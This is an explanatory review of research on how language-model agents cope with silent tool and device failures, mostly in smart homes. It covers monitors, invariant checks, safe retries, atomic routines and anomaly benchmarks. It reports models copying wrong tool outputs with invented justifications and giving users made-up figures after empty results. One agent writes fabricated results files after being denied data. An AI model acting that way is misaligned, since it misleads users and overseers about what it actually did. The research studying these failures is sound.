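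In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 simple arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator, which had a digit changed, the decimal point moved or the sign flipped. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Adding one sentence that said the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model also reasoned step by step.

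That success depended on the model being able to do the sum itself. It can estimate that 120 times 131 is more than 10,000, but it has no similar way to tell whether a back door is locked. Sun and colleagues also tried a simulated household, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged from a picture whether an object detector had labelled objects correctly. Here too the models could check the tool's output, this time against the picture, but their best F1 scores (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 100 as perfect) were only 69 and 67.

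When Kaynar and colleagues removed the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before each step), fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial results, but the share of correct answers stayed almost the same. A developer who switched off reasoning to make a voice assistant faster might therefore see no drop in successful tasks and miss the increase in confident errors.

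The most elaborate remedy was a monitor that combined a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews every step and can tell the agent, for instance, to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the code extracts the main values and searches for them in the tool outputs. If it finds none of them, the agent has to revise the answer. The code also recalculates any total, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the second model checks that the answer addresses the original question.

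An early version of the monitor asked the second model whether the answer was fabricated. It did little better than chance: of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku, however, fabricated less but gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, a delay that someone waiting for a light to turn on would notice.

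When results were partial, the monitor cut fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks but without the last model check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because its step-by-step review starts only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't contain one.

The code checks fail here for a more basic reason. The right answer depends on the complete data, but the agent calculates its answer from only the rows that the tool returned. The monitor repeats the calculation on the same rows, so the two agree however much data is missing. In the revenue example, both get 32,000. In the house example, checking whether every listed door is locked gives "yes" for the same four doors every time. A health chatbot that averages a week's sleep from the four nights it received would pass the same test.

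Only evidence from outside *T* can expose the gap. For the doors, the harness could compare every reply with a list of the six sensors that should report, and report any missing ones to the model. This takes a few lines of code, though somebody has to update the list when the family adds a door. It would not work for a question about total revenue unless the harness had an independent record of how many rows to expect.

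Some agents can also repair the fault. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change the permissions on a protected file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. An assistant in Home Assistant cannot make this kind of repair because it cannot perform administrative tasks, and few people would want a language model to give itself access to a sensor they had withheld.

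### How often real services fail silently

The faults in RetryRealistic are artificial, so they don't show whether real services behave like this. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to the live services of 27 companies. One service searches for people by job and employer size. A request for the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people, but the same request with "vice_president" found none. When the team wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit. Each reply carried the web's standard code for success.

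Li and colleagues found that whether a wrong request produced an error depended on how the service had published its rules. Some rules are in a machine-readable description, such as a list of permitted values, which software can check before it passes on the request. Others are written only in prose for people. Requests that broke machine-readable rules produced an explicit error in all 111 cases, while requests that broke prose-only rules failed silently in 44 of 61. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 request fields in 2,501 public service descriptions had any rule that software could check.

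The team then gave ordinary tasks to twelve models from eight families. The documentation for one field gave a single example of a valid value and no list. The models chose a value that the service did not accept in all 88 attempts. After the team added the full list to the machine-readable description, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts.

The user often bore the consequences of such a failure. Of 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the model tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. It told the user that nothing matched in 41% of the 94 and supplied an invented figure in 12%. Many answers included some hedging, but as Li and colleagues point out, a hedge passes the problem to a user who knows less about the request than the agent did.

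*SilentProbe* discloses an affiliation with Monid, whose gateway it used to reach the services. The gateway's own checks produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those results are better evidence about machine-readable rules than about the good behaviour of the 27 companies. The study also used a convenience sample of cheap, read-only services. The advice to publish a full list of permitted values is still sound, and it applies to smart-home hubs too. A similar mismatch of names may explain why the Home Assistant user could get the office temperature with only one of two wordings.

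Public research databases have the same problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 of them, including catalogues of genes, proteins and scientific papers, and found at least one silent fault in 11. Ten ignored a misspelled or misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which in one case was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 that the team could check for missing records returned fewer than requested and gave no error. In a smart home, this last fault could leave the back door out of the data an assistant receives.

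Both teams deliberately put mistakes in their requests, so their figures show what happens after a mistake, not how often an assistant will meet one. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which comes closer to everyday traffic, describes software that learns what normal replies look like and flags unusual ones. The software flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded replies from 427 public tools. But nobody checked every flag, and the same software flagged 1.39% of replies in artificial workflows with no faults, so the 0.80% is not a failure rate either.

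In a set of faults copied from real incidents, the learned checks caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as a number out of range, but only 6 of 27 that altered a plausible piece of text. They would tend to miss a lock state of "locked" that should be "unlocked".

### Testing an answer with more questions

Dip and colleagues take a different approach, which is to ask the service extra questions whose answers must fit together. They call such a relation an invariant, meaning something that holds for every correct service whatever data it contains. For a count with several conditions, their invariant is

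*N*(*A* and *C*) + *N*(*A* and not *C*) = *N*(*A*)

where *N* is the number that the service returns, *C* is the last condition and *A* stands for all the others. Every record that meets *A* either meets *C* or does not, so the two counts on the left must add up to the one on the right.

In the house, let *A* be "outside door" and *C* be "unlocked". With six outside doors, one of them unlocked, a correct hub gives 1 + 5 = 6. If the hub does not recognise the word "unlocked" and ignores that condition, it returns 6 for both counts on the left, which add up to 12 instead of 6. The harness can then flag the count as unreliable, but it still can't determine how many doors are unlocked.

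Missing sensors are a harder case. If the hub has dropped the back door and the garage door from all its lists, it counts zero unlocked doors, four that are not unlocked and four in total. The test passes because 0 + 4 = 4, and the assistant gives the wrong answer. If the hub still includes the two missing doors in the total but puts them in neither group, the test fails because 0 + 4 does not equal 6. Dip and colleagues list missing values as a limitation because they can break the identity even when the service is working correctly, but a household needs that alarm when a door sensor has stopped reporting.

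Detection varied similarly across the team's experiments. A related test, which changes a filter's value and checks that the count changes too, caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names in the real databases. Together with the count identity, it also caught mistyped filter values in all 15 trials. After finishing the method, the team invented six new faults and ran 36 counting tasks with each. The count test caught three of these faults almost every time and a fourth in 15 of the 36 tasks. It never caught the other two because they distorted every count consistently.

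Detecting the problem was the easier part. In the main experiment, agents answered counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records while faults in the service distorted the counts. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers under four arrangements. The first column of figures gives the average for seven open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120b.

| What the harness does | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
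|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warns the model of a failed test | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warns, and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withholds the value | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning hardly changed the open models' answers. Many of the models stated lower confidence after the warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it, but the models still reported the number. Allowing them to say that the count could not be determined helped a lot on average, though one open model still gave wrong answers 59% of the time. Only withholding the value worked for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception in that it responded well to warnings, but with no protection it gave more wrong answers than Terra or Luna.

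Withholding reduces wrong answers by leaving questions unanswered. When the service was faulty, it cut the open models' share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other replies said that the count was unknown. When the service was working, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks met a fault, protected agents would answer an estimated 67% of all tasks, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. This is a good trade-off for a bedtime question about locks, because "I can't confirm that all the doors are locked" prompts somebody to check them.

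Dip and colleagues also tested a version that tried to repair a bad count by another route instead of withholding it. On the 216 tasks with newly invented faults, this version returned 79 correct counts, compared with 41 for withholding, but it also returned 102 wrong ones and labelled 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. The same risk arises when a door sensor stops reporting and the harness gives the model its last known state, "locked", without marking it as old.

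### Wrong values and old values

A complete reply can also contain one wrong value. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use online shopping as the setting in *RITE*. In one of their examples, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions a blockchain-based token for fans. After an update, the tool that summarises the user's interests returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is plausible, but any recommendation based on it will be wrong.

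*RITE* tests every model on the same error at the same point in a task. The team recorded real shopping workflows, stopped each one partway and made three versions of the record: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an obvious failure that gave no value. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then continued from each version. The models did better with no value than with a plausible wrong one. They completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the obvious failure and only 28% to 40% with the plausible wrong value.

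Claude Opus 4.8 detected the silent error most often, in 34% of cases. Wrong numbers were easier to detect than wrong categories. When a tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, the models detected the error only about 10% of the time.

Models often failed even after noticing the problem. In those cases, they completed 65.5% of the tasks when they called the original tool again, compared with 38.7% when they did not. Some models fetched the right value, then replaced it with a guess or added claims that the data did not support. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring the model to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. GLM-5.2 then repeated the original call more than three times as often, but its final success improved only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve.

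These results are probably optimistic for a home with a faulty sensor. In *RITE*, the agent could recover the right value by calling the original tool again, but a thermometer stuck on 16 will return 16 every time.

Zhang and colleagues list outdated data as one of seven types of silent error, but none of their test cases includes it. They left it out because an agent can recognise an outdated value only if it has evidence with dates, and their agents had none. A planner that receives "21.9 °C" without a time likewise can't tell whether the reading is outdated.

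There is some evidence from live web services. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI search services about public pages and counted an answer as stale only when a control answer matched the page and the test answer did not. Anthropic's service gave stale answers for 20 pages, compared with 3 pages where the control answer was wrong, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The results for OpenAI, Google and xAI were inconclusive. The method detected only about half of the stale answers, which suggests that the age of data is hard to judge from outside, even for researchers looking for the problem.

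### Where the error message appears

When a tool does report an error, the model's next step depends partly on where the message appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* with 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, appeared in the tool's reply, as errors normally do, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the team removed the failed call and put the same error in a note attached to the user's message, those five almost always took the right next step.

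The change had a bad side effect on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. An explicit instruction not to call any tool again stopped it in 0 of 60 cases, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user turn after the failed call. In a later test, the larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time with the ordinary error, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and the note placed after it. A harness that removes failed sensor calls from the conversation to save space could cause the same problem.

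Woo and colleagues built the safer arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, perhaps because improving one step is not enough to make a long task succeed. It cannot help with the four locked doors, because there is no error message to move.

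The most encouraging result came from a small trial in which a data service refused a coding agent access. With an added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the note, it wrote one in a third of the runs with a smaller model and half of those with a larger one. The contents of those files had to be made up, because the agent couldn't get the data.

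The note for temporary errors tells the model that a retry should work. Reading a door sensor twice does no harm, but retrying a command can carry it out twice if the first attempt worked and only the reply was lost. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice, and it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

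## How can the assistant tell whether its command worked?

Suppose a parent asks the assistant at bedtime to lock the back door and set the alarm. The planner makes the right tool calls and the hub sends the commands. The house may still end up in any of these states:

| What went wrong | What the assistant receives | The house |
|---|---|---|
| The command never reached the lock | No reply | Door unlocked |
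| The door locked, but the acknowledgement got lost | No reply | Door locked |
| The lock accepted the command, but the bolt jammed | An acknowledgement | Door unlocked |
| The door locked, but the alarm did not respond | A success for the lock, a timeout for the alarm | Door locked, alarm off |

The planner cannot tell a lost command from a lost acknowledgement, because both produce a timeout. A jammed bolt is more dangerous because it produces no error. The assistant tells the parent that the door is locked, so nobody has a reason to check.

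### Which commands are safe to repeat

The simplest response to a timeout is to send the command again. This works for "lock", because locking a locked door changes nothing. Engineers call such a command idempotent. If *f*(*s*) is the state that a command produces from state *s*, the command is idempotent when

*f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*)

"Toggle", which switches a device to its opposite state, fails this test because *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*. If a heater turned on but its acknowledgement got lost, a second "toggle" would turn it off. "Dispense" fails too, because each repetition adds another meal to the cat's bowl or another dose to the pill tray.

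The Matter standard includes both commands that specify a final state and commands that change the current one. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated home built on Matter, where an ordinary switch accepts On, Off and Toggle. Its thermostats accept SetpointRaiseLower, which changes the target temperature by a given amount. If the planner raises a nursery's target by two degrees and repeats the command after a lost acknowledgement, the target goes up by four. Setting the target to 20 degrees avoids this problem, so a harness should offer the planner commands that specify the final state wherever they exist.

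A command to dispense a pill doesn't specify a final state, so repeating it could release a second dose. To prevent this, the dispenser's maker can have the harness number each request and the dispenser ignore any request whose number it has already handled. Without this feature, someone has to check the tray before the assistant tries again.

Even a "lock" command is safe to repeat only while nothing else has changed. If the hub keeps retrying for a minute and the parent steps outside to the bins in that time, a retry that succeeds will lock them out.

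### Reading the result back

The assistant can check whether a command worked by reading the device's state afterwards, as long as the reading does not just repeat what the command requested. A hub may store "locked" as soon as the acknowledgement arrives, and a later query will return that stored value even if the bolt has not moved. A switch in the door frame that the bolt presses when fully extended gives independent evidence.

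The nursery heater works the same way. If its plug also measures power, a reading near zero shows that the heater's own switch is off. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, which is what the parent cares about, but it responds slowly.

Seo and colleagues' simulator shows why the timing of the check matters. Every tenth of a second, it adds up the effects of all the devices that are running and then moves the result slightly towards the room's normal level:

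*y* = *x* + Σ Δ*x*ᵢ

*x*′ = *y* + α Δ*t* (*b* − *y*)

Here *x* is the current temperature, humidity or dust level, Δ*x*ᵢ is the effect of device *i* in one step, *b* is the level with no device running, Δ*t* is 0.1 seconds and *x*′ is the new value. For temperature, α is 0.0002 per second, so a room takes about 83 minutes to lose 63% of its extra warmth after the heater goes off. The same change takes about 100 seconds for humidity and 10 seconds for dust. Seo and colleagues chose these values to test agents, not to model physics accurately, but real rooms also warm slowly. A thermometer reading taken ten seconds after a heater comes on is therefore very weak evidence of whether the heater works.

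Checking too early can also make a successful command look like a failure. In one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 told dimmable lights to fade over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked the brightness immediately. The model's success rate was 44%, and it rose to 62% when a three-second delay was allowed. An assistant that checked a command too early might send a second one to a light that was still responding to the first.

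### Commands that run later

*SimuHome* contains 600 test episodes, and in half of them the agent should recognise that the request is impossible. Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents. The better models handled direct commands well but had much more trouble with scheduled ones. The table gives percentage success rates for possible requests.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control a named device now | 84 | 86 |
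| Act at a set time | 50 | 60 |
| Act when another device finishes | 46 | 72 |
| Coordinate the timing of several devices | 34 | 56 |

GPT-5.1 did better by reasoning at length, but it took about two minutes per episode on the scheduling tasks.

Error messages explain part of the difference. When an agent sends an invalid direct command, the simulator returns an error and the agent can try again. In a comparison of four models, more than 40% of the successful direct-control episodes included such a recovery. The scheduling tool, however, confirms only that it has registered the plan. If a scheduled command later fails, the agent receives no error. The agents' standing instructions included a warning about this and the rule "never claim successful operations without confirmation".

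The team then tested whether GPT-4.1 could repair the 85 feasible scheduling tasks it had failed. In one experiment, the simulator prompted the model every five minutes, and again just after the scheduled time, to review its plan and check the home. The model repaired only 7 of the 85. In the other, a simulated user told the model that the device was not in the expected state, and the model repaired 52. GPT-4.1 could read the state of the home in both experiments, so its main weakness was in detecting that something was wrong.

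Seo and colleagues call the second result an upper bound, because the simulator had access to the user's actual intent. A real harness could provide part of this help. When the planner schedules a heater for 6:00, the harness could record the expected state and compare it with a power reading at 6:01. This check would detect that the heater had not come on, but not that the planner had chosen the wrong hour.

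They also suggest letting an agent test its plan in a fast simulation before using it in the real home. The test could reveal that the plan sets a fan's speed without first switching the fan on, but it could reveal a jammed bolt only if the simulation already included one.

*SimuHome* does not inject device or network faults, and the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result. The failures it reports come from the agents' own mistakes, such as wrong commands and miscalculated times, so its success rates don't show how often an assistant would notice a broken lock.

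*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, finds a similar weakness in larger homes. It tests 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest with 135 devices in 31 rooms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, succeeded in 94% of simple control tasks but 64% of scheduled automations when it had to look up the home's state with tools.

Scores also fell as homes grew. When the models received a summary of the whole home at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 95.3% in the simplest homes to 83.8% in the largest. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, which a household might run on its own computer, dropped from 73.3% to 46.7%. In these tasks, an agent also fails if it changes a device unrelated to the request. A household would need to check for such changes too, because reading back only the bedroom heater would not reveal that the planner had also switched on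 the nursery heater.

The simulator in *SMH-Bench* rejects an invalid command and leaves the home unchanged, so the failure is easy to detect. The benchmark describes no jammed devices, lost acknowledgements or broken connections. Newer models than those tested in either benchmark are now available and may well score higher, but a better model does not by itself provide the error message that is missing when a scheduled command fails.

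### When half a routine fails

A routine is a list of commands that belong together. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of closing a window and then turning on the air conditioner. If the window doesn't close, cool air escapes outside. If the air conditioner doesn't turn on, the house may overheat because the window is closed.

SafeHome, software for a home hub, applies a principle from databases called atomicity, which means that a routine takes effect either completely or not at all. The user marks each command as "must" or "best-effort". When a "must" command fails, SafeHome stops the routine, reverses the commands it has already carried out and tells the user. When a "best-effort" command fails, the routine continues. In a routine for leaving the house, for example, locking the door might be a "must" and turning off the lights "best-effort", so that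 a dead bulb does not leave the door unlocked.

SafeHome cannot undo some actions. It can turn off a sprinkler, but the lawn stays wet. Undoing a command can also be worse than leaving the routine half finished. If the parent marked both the lock and the alarm as "must", an alarm failure would make SafeHome unlock the door again. Marking the alarm as best-effort instead keeps the door locked and still produces a warning. Whoever writes a routine has to decide which partial result is safest.

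The timing of a device failure also matters. Suppose the window motor stops responding after the window has closed but before the air conditioner starts. SafeHome's strictest settings cancel the routine, while its most relaxed setting lets it finish because the window is already closed. That makes sense for a window, but not for an extractor fan that has to keep running while a gas heater is on.

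SafeHome checks each device every second and marks it as failed if it does not respond within 100 milliseconds. This detects a lock with a flat battery, but not a jammed lock whose radio still works. Ahsan and colleagues considered only devices that stop responding, whether or not they recover, and excluded devices that report false information. SafeHome can also work out a device's current state from its record of commands, without querying the device. If a jammed lock acknowledged a command to lock, that record would probably show the door as locked.

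Unlike the two benchmarks, Ahsan and colleagues injected device failures. In an emulation with 25 devices and 100 routines, they made a quarter of the devices fail at a random moment. The relaxed setting cancelled more routines than the strict ones, but it undid the smallest share of the commands in each cancelled routine. In tests based on real homes and a factory, the relaxed setting was at most 23.1% slower than sending every command immediately. None of these experiments used a language model, but a harness could apply the same rules to a planner's commands.

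The rules would also help when two requests overlap. In one of Ahsan and colleagues' examples, a robotic bin is rolling out through the garage when someone starts a bedtime routine that closes the garage door. SafeHome makes each routine reserve the devices it needs, so the bedtime routine cannot close the door on the bin.

### Approvals that expire

A command can run correctly and still be wrong because conditions have changed since the assistant checked them. An assistant might check that the garage doorway is clear, wait two seconds for another model to approve closing the door, and then close it on a child who has just walked in. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

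Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in this way. They used five simulators, none of them a home: a wireless sensor network, a system for managing cloud computers, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an object-detection service and a system that assigns computing jobs. In each one, a fixed rule defined which actions were acceptable, such as keeping lost data packets below 10%. The team took an action that was acceptable at step *t* and applied the same rule to the same action *K* steps later. With *g* = 1 for acceptable and *g* = 0 for unacceptable, the expiry rate is

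*R*(*K*) = Pr(*g* at *t* + *K* is 0 | the system approved the action and *g* at *t* was 1)

The main results use a delay of eight steps. A two-second approval would take eight steps in a system that updates every quarter of a second, but the length of a step differs between simulators.

The team's remedy gives each approval an expiry time. An approval lasts for about *m*/*v* steps, up to a fixed maximum, where *m* is the distance between the current reading and the limit, and *v* is a running average of how much the reading has changed per step. Suppose a heater may start only if the room is below 22 degrees, and the room is now at 20. If the temperature has been changing by 0.1 degrees a minute, the approval lasts 20 minutes. If sunlight makes it change by 0.5 degrees a minute, the approval lasts four minutes. Once the approval expires, the system uses a fallback action instead.

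| Simulated system | Approvals that expired, no time limit (%) | With the calculated limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud management | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Sensor network | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-repairing marketplace | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Object detection | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Job assignment | 3.4 | 0.6 |

A system could also get a low expiry rate by rejecting nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues checked for this only in the sensor network, where the simulator scores overall performance. The score was −960 both without a limit and with the calculated one, but fell to −1,200 with a single fixed age limit for all approvals. The calculated limit therefore blocked little of value there, though the other four systems might behave differently.

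The fixed rule, not a language model, gave all the approvals in the table. In a separate test on the sensor network, the team collected approvals from four models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Eight steps later, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable. Some of these may have been unacceptable from the start, so the figures combine the effects of bad judgement and delay. The team has not yet tested the time limit on approvals from a language model.

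The method works for a room that warms gradually, but not for a doorway, where a child can appear without any earlier change in the readings. The harness should check a presence sensor immediately before the door moves, and the door needs its own mechanism for stopping if something is in its path.

### Leases in a working home

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts freshness checks into a small home with real devices. The system uses four language-model agents: a root agent that takes requests and authorises actions, two managers that control the devices, and a librarian that records events in Git. Git is software that keeps every version of a set of files and gives each version, called a commit, its own identifier.

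A request passes through four stages:

1. **Ground.** The agent handling the request loads the recorded state of the devices, the current policy and the identifier of the latest commit.
2. **Propose.** The root agent divides the request into tasks, and the managers turn these into device commands without sending them.
3. **Verify and grant.** The root agent checks that each proposal is based on the current record, fits what the user wants and complies with the policy. If so, it issues a lease, which is a short-lived permission for that action.
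4. **Execute and record.** The manager sends the command with its lease and reports the outcome, which the librarian records.

The lease lists the manager, the device, the permitted operation and its limits, the commits for the home's state and the policy, an expiry time and a reason. Before a command reaches a device, ordinary code blocks it if its lease is missing, expired, too narrow for the command or tied to an outdated commit. For example, a lease to set the lights to 60% brightness would not allow a manager to set them to 100%.

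To test this, Zhan and colleagues restarted a manager and had it resend an old command. HearthNet rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases, and it rejected no valid ones. Five trials are far too few to judge a language model, but the small number matters less for code that compares identifiers. The test home had only about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. Crashing an agent is a real software fault, but Zhan and colleagues report no tests with broken devices or lost network messages.

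A current commit also proves only that the record has not changed. If somebody opens a window by hand and no sensor reports it, the old commit still looks current. If a bolt jams but the acknowledgement is normal, HearthNet would probably record a success. HearthNet protects well against an agent that has missed recorded events, but it needs independent sensors to detect unrecorded ones.

Crash recovery can also cause a command to run twice. When a manager stops responding, the root agent sorts that manager's tasks into confirmed, in flight and blocked. It reissues an in-flight task only if another working manager can do it and the current state and policy allow a new lease. This is reasonable for a "lock" command. But if the manager dispensed a cat's meal and crashed before reporting it, the recorded state might still allow the root agent to reissue the task, and the cat would be fed twice.

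### Do recovery strategies help?

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested whether different ways of prompting a model improve its response to failures. They compared single answers from an ordinary prompt, single answers from an automatically improved prompt, and two looping methods, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model repeatedly reasons, acts and observes the result. Reflexion adds written notes about what went wrong, which the model can use in later steps.

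Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 failure scenarios. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 25 for the final test. The scenarios include cloud outages, broken network connections, conflicting sensor readings and half-finished automations. The score is F1, which here penalises both wrong and missing commands.

Scores across six models ranged from 33.2 to 48.6. Averaged over the six models, the ordinary prompt scored 43.4, the improved prompt 43.2, and the looping methods ReAct and Reflexion 43.5 and 42.3. With only 25 scenarios, most individual scores have a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the test cannot show which method is better. These results give little support for Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that the looping methods did better as a whole than ordinary prompts, or for their recommendation to use them for responding to failures.

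The low scores are more informative than the ranking, though a model could lose points for a sensible plan that differed from the expected one. The faults existed only in the written scenarios. The researchers connected their agents to a Home Assistant system with a real light and some dummy devices, but they do not describe breaking any device or connection to see whether an agent could recover.

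### When the cloud goes down

A device can also end up in a bad state because commands cannot reach it. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, took hundreds of apps and websites offline. AWS blamed a problem with DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. Owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds, which heat and cool the mattress, complained that the app had stopped working and that their beds were stuck too warm or tilted.

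This incident shows how much the beds depended on the cloud. Even a perfect planner could not have cooled a bed that its commands could not reach, so the incident is not evidence of a planner's error. Eight Sleep later added an "outage mode" for controlling the bed without the cloud, but local control helps only while the equipment in the home works. Dent (2026), in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs following a 'mass bricking'*, reports a separate incident in which some of the company's products stopped working and needed replacement.

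Cloud outages have continued. ITPro describes another at AWS in 2026, after a data centre in Virginia overheated. AWS had to restore services including AWS IoT Core, which companies use to communicate with their devices.

SafeHome runs on a hub in the home, so it can keep controlling local devices without an internet connection. HearthNet also keeps its records and device control at home, but its language models run in the cloud. During an outage, HearthNet could still refuse an expired lease but could not plan how to cool an overheated bedroom.

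## Can a language model tell a broken sensor from a real hazard at home?

Suppose a kitchen smoke detector reports smoke at three in the morning, while the kitchen thermometer stays at 19 degrees and nothing moves. The cause could be a smouldering cable or a spider inside the detector, but the assistant receives the same text either way. A wrong guess either wakes the family for nothing or may let them sleep through a fire.

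The steady temperature reading is only weak evidence that the smoke reading is false, because a smouldering fire can produce smoke long before it warms the room. A second smoke detector in the hall would help more. Even if the assistant correctly concludes that the kitchen detector is broken, it should still tell somebody, because the kitchen no longer has a working smoke detector.

The largest test of language models in this area asks an easier question, which is whether they notice that anything is wrong at all.

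### A test with made-up anomalies

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 4,400 descriptions of homes, half of them normal and half anomalous. Of these, 2,000 are snapshots, which list the states of 62 devices at one moment along with details such as the weather. One snapshot shows a living room at 21.7 degrees on a sunny afternoon, with the air conditioner cooling and the heater on. The other 2,400 are sequences of timed events, such as a tap turning on or a light going off, with a short description of the household. The sequences average about 400 events, and the longest has 4,732.

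The anomalies fall into 15 categories, including device malfunctions, network disconnections and safety hazards such as gas, smoke and water leaks. Some of the normal cases come from a public dataset recorded in real homes. GPT-5 wrote the rest from short scenarios, such as an office worker coming home at half past six.

Recording real faults and emergencies is expensive, so the team made its anomalies by editing normal cases. They changed each snapshot as little as possible, for example by switching on the heater and the air conditioner together. They edited sequences by removing or delaying events, altering readings, or adding events written by hand. GPT-5-mini checked the artificial sequences for contradictions, and the team corrected those it flagged. People then reviewed 200 of these sequences and found 197 acceptable.

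This method gives every case a known answer, but the answer is sometimes debatable. In one published example, a kitchen tap reports "on" at 7:15, 8:41 and 10:11, and the front-door sensor detects movement at 8:49. According to the answer key, the tap has been running for hours, possibly because somebody forgot to turn it off. The log would look the same if the person had used the tap three times and the "off" messages had been lost. The example has no water meter, which would settle the question. One type of anomaly is called "apparent anomaly mostly seasonal", which sounds like a normal situation.

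### What the models found and missed

Recall is the share of real anomalies that a model reports, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it reports as anomalous. These are the results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Snapshots: recall | Snapshots: false positive rate | Sequences: recall | Sequences: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 5.5 | 48.8 | 22.2 |
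| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85.2 | 29.7 | 79.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 41.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1 | 7.4 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3 | 37.5 | 61.7 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues describe their false positive rate as the share of alarms that are false, but their figures fit the standard definition, the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases, GPT-5's detection rate of 68.9% and false positive rate of 5.5% on snapshots imply that 68.9 / (68.9 + 5.5) = 92.6% of its alarms were correct, which matches the precision they report. Under their written description, the false positive rate would have been 7.4%.

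GPT-5 raised few false alarms on snapshots but missed almost a third of the anomalies. On sequences, it missed slightly more than half. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nine out of ten anomalies in the sequences but also raised an alarm in 78% of the normal sequences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest F1 score on sequences, 67.6. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. By this measure, Gemini was hardly better than a program that called every sequence anomalous, which would score 66.7, with 100% recall and 50% precision. GPT-5 scored only 57.1, although it was much better at separating normal sequences from anomalous ones.

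GPT-5's false positive rate on snapshots may be low partly because GPT-5 wrote some of the normal cases. A model is probably less likely to wrongly flag a case that it wrote as normal. The published results don't separate the cases GPT-5 wrote from those recorded in real homes, so it is hard to know how much this affects the rate.

Small models did badly. Qwen3-8B flagged 41.3% of anomalous snapshots as anomalous, but also 37.5% of normal ones, so an alarm was weak evidence of an anomaly. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Llama-3.1-8B found only 8% of the anomalies in snapshots. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B classified every sequence as normal.

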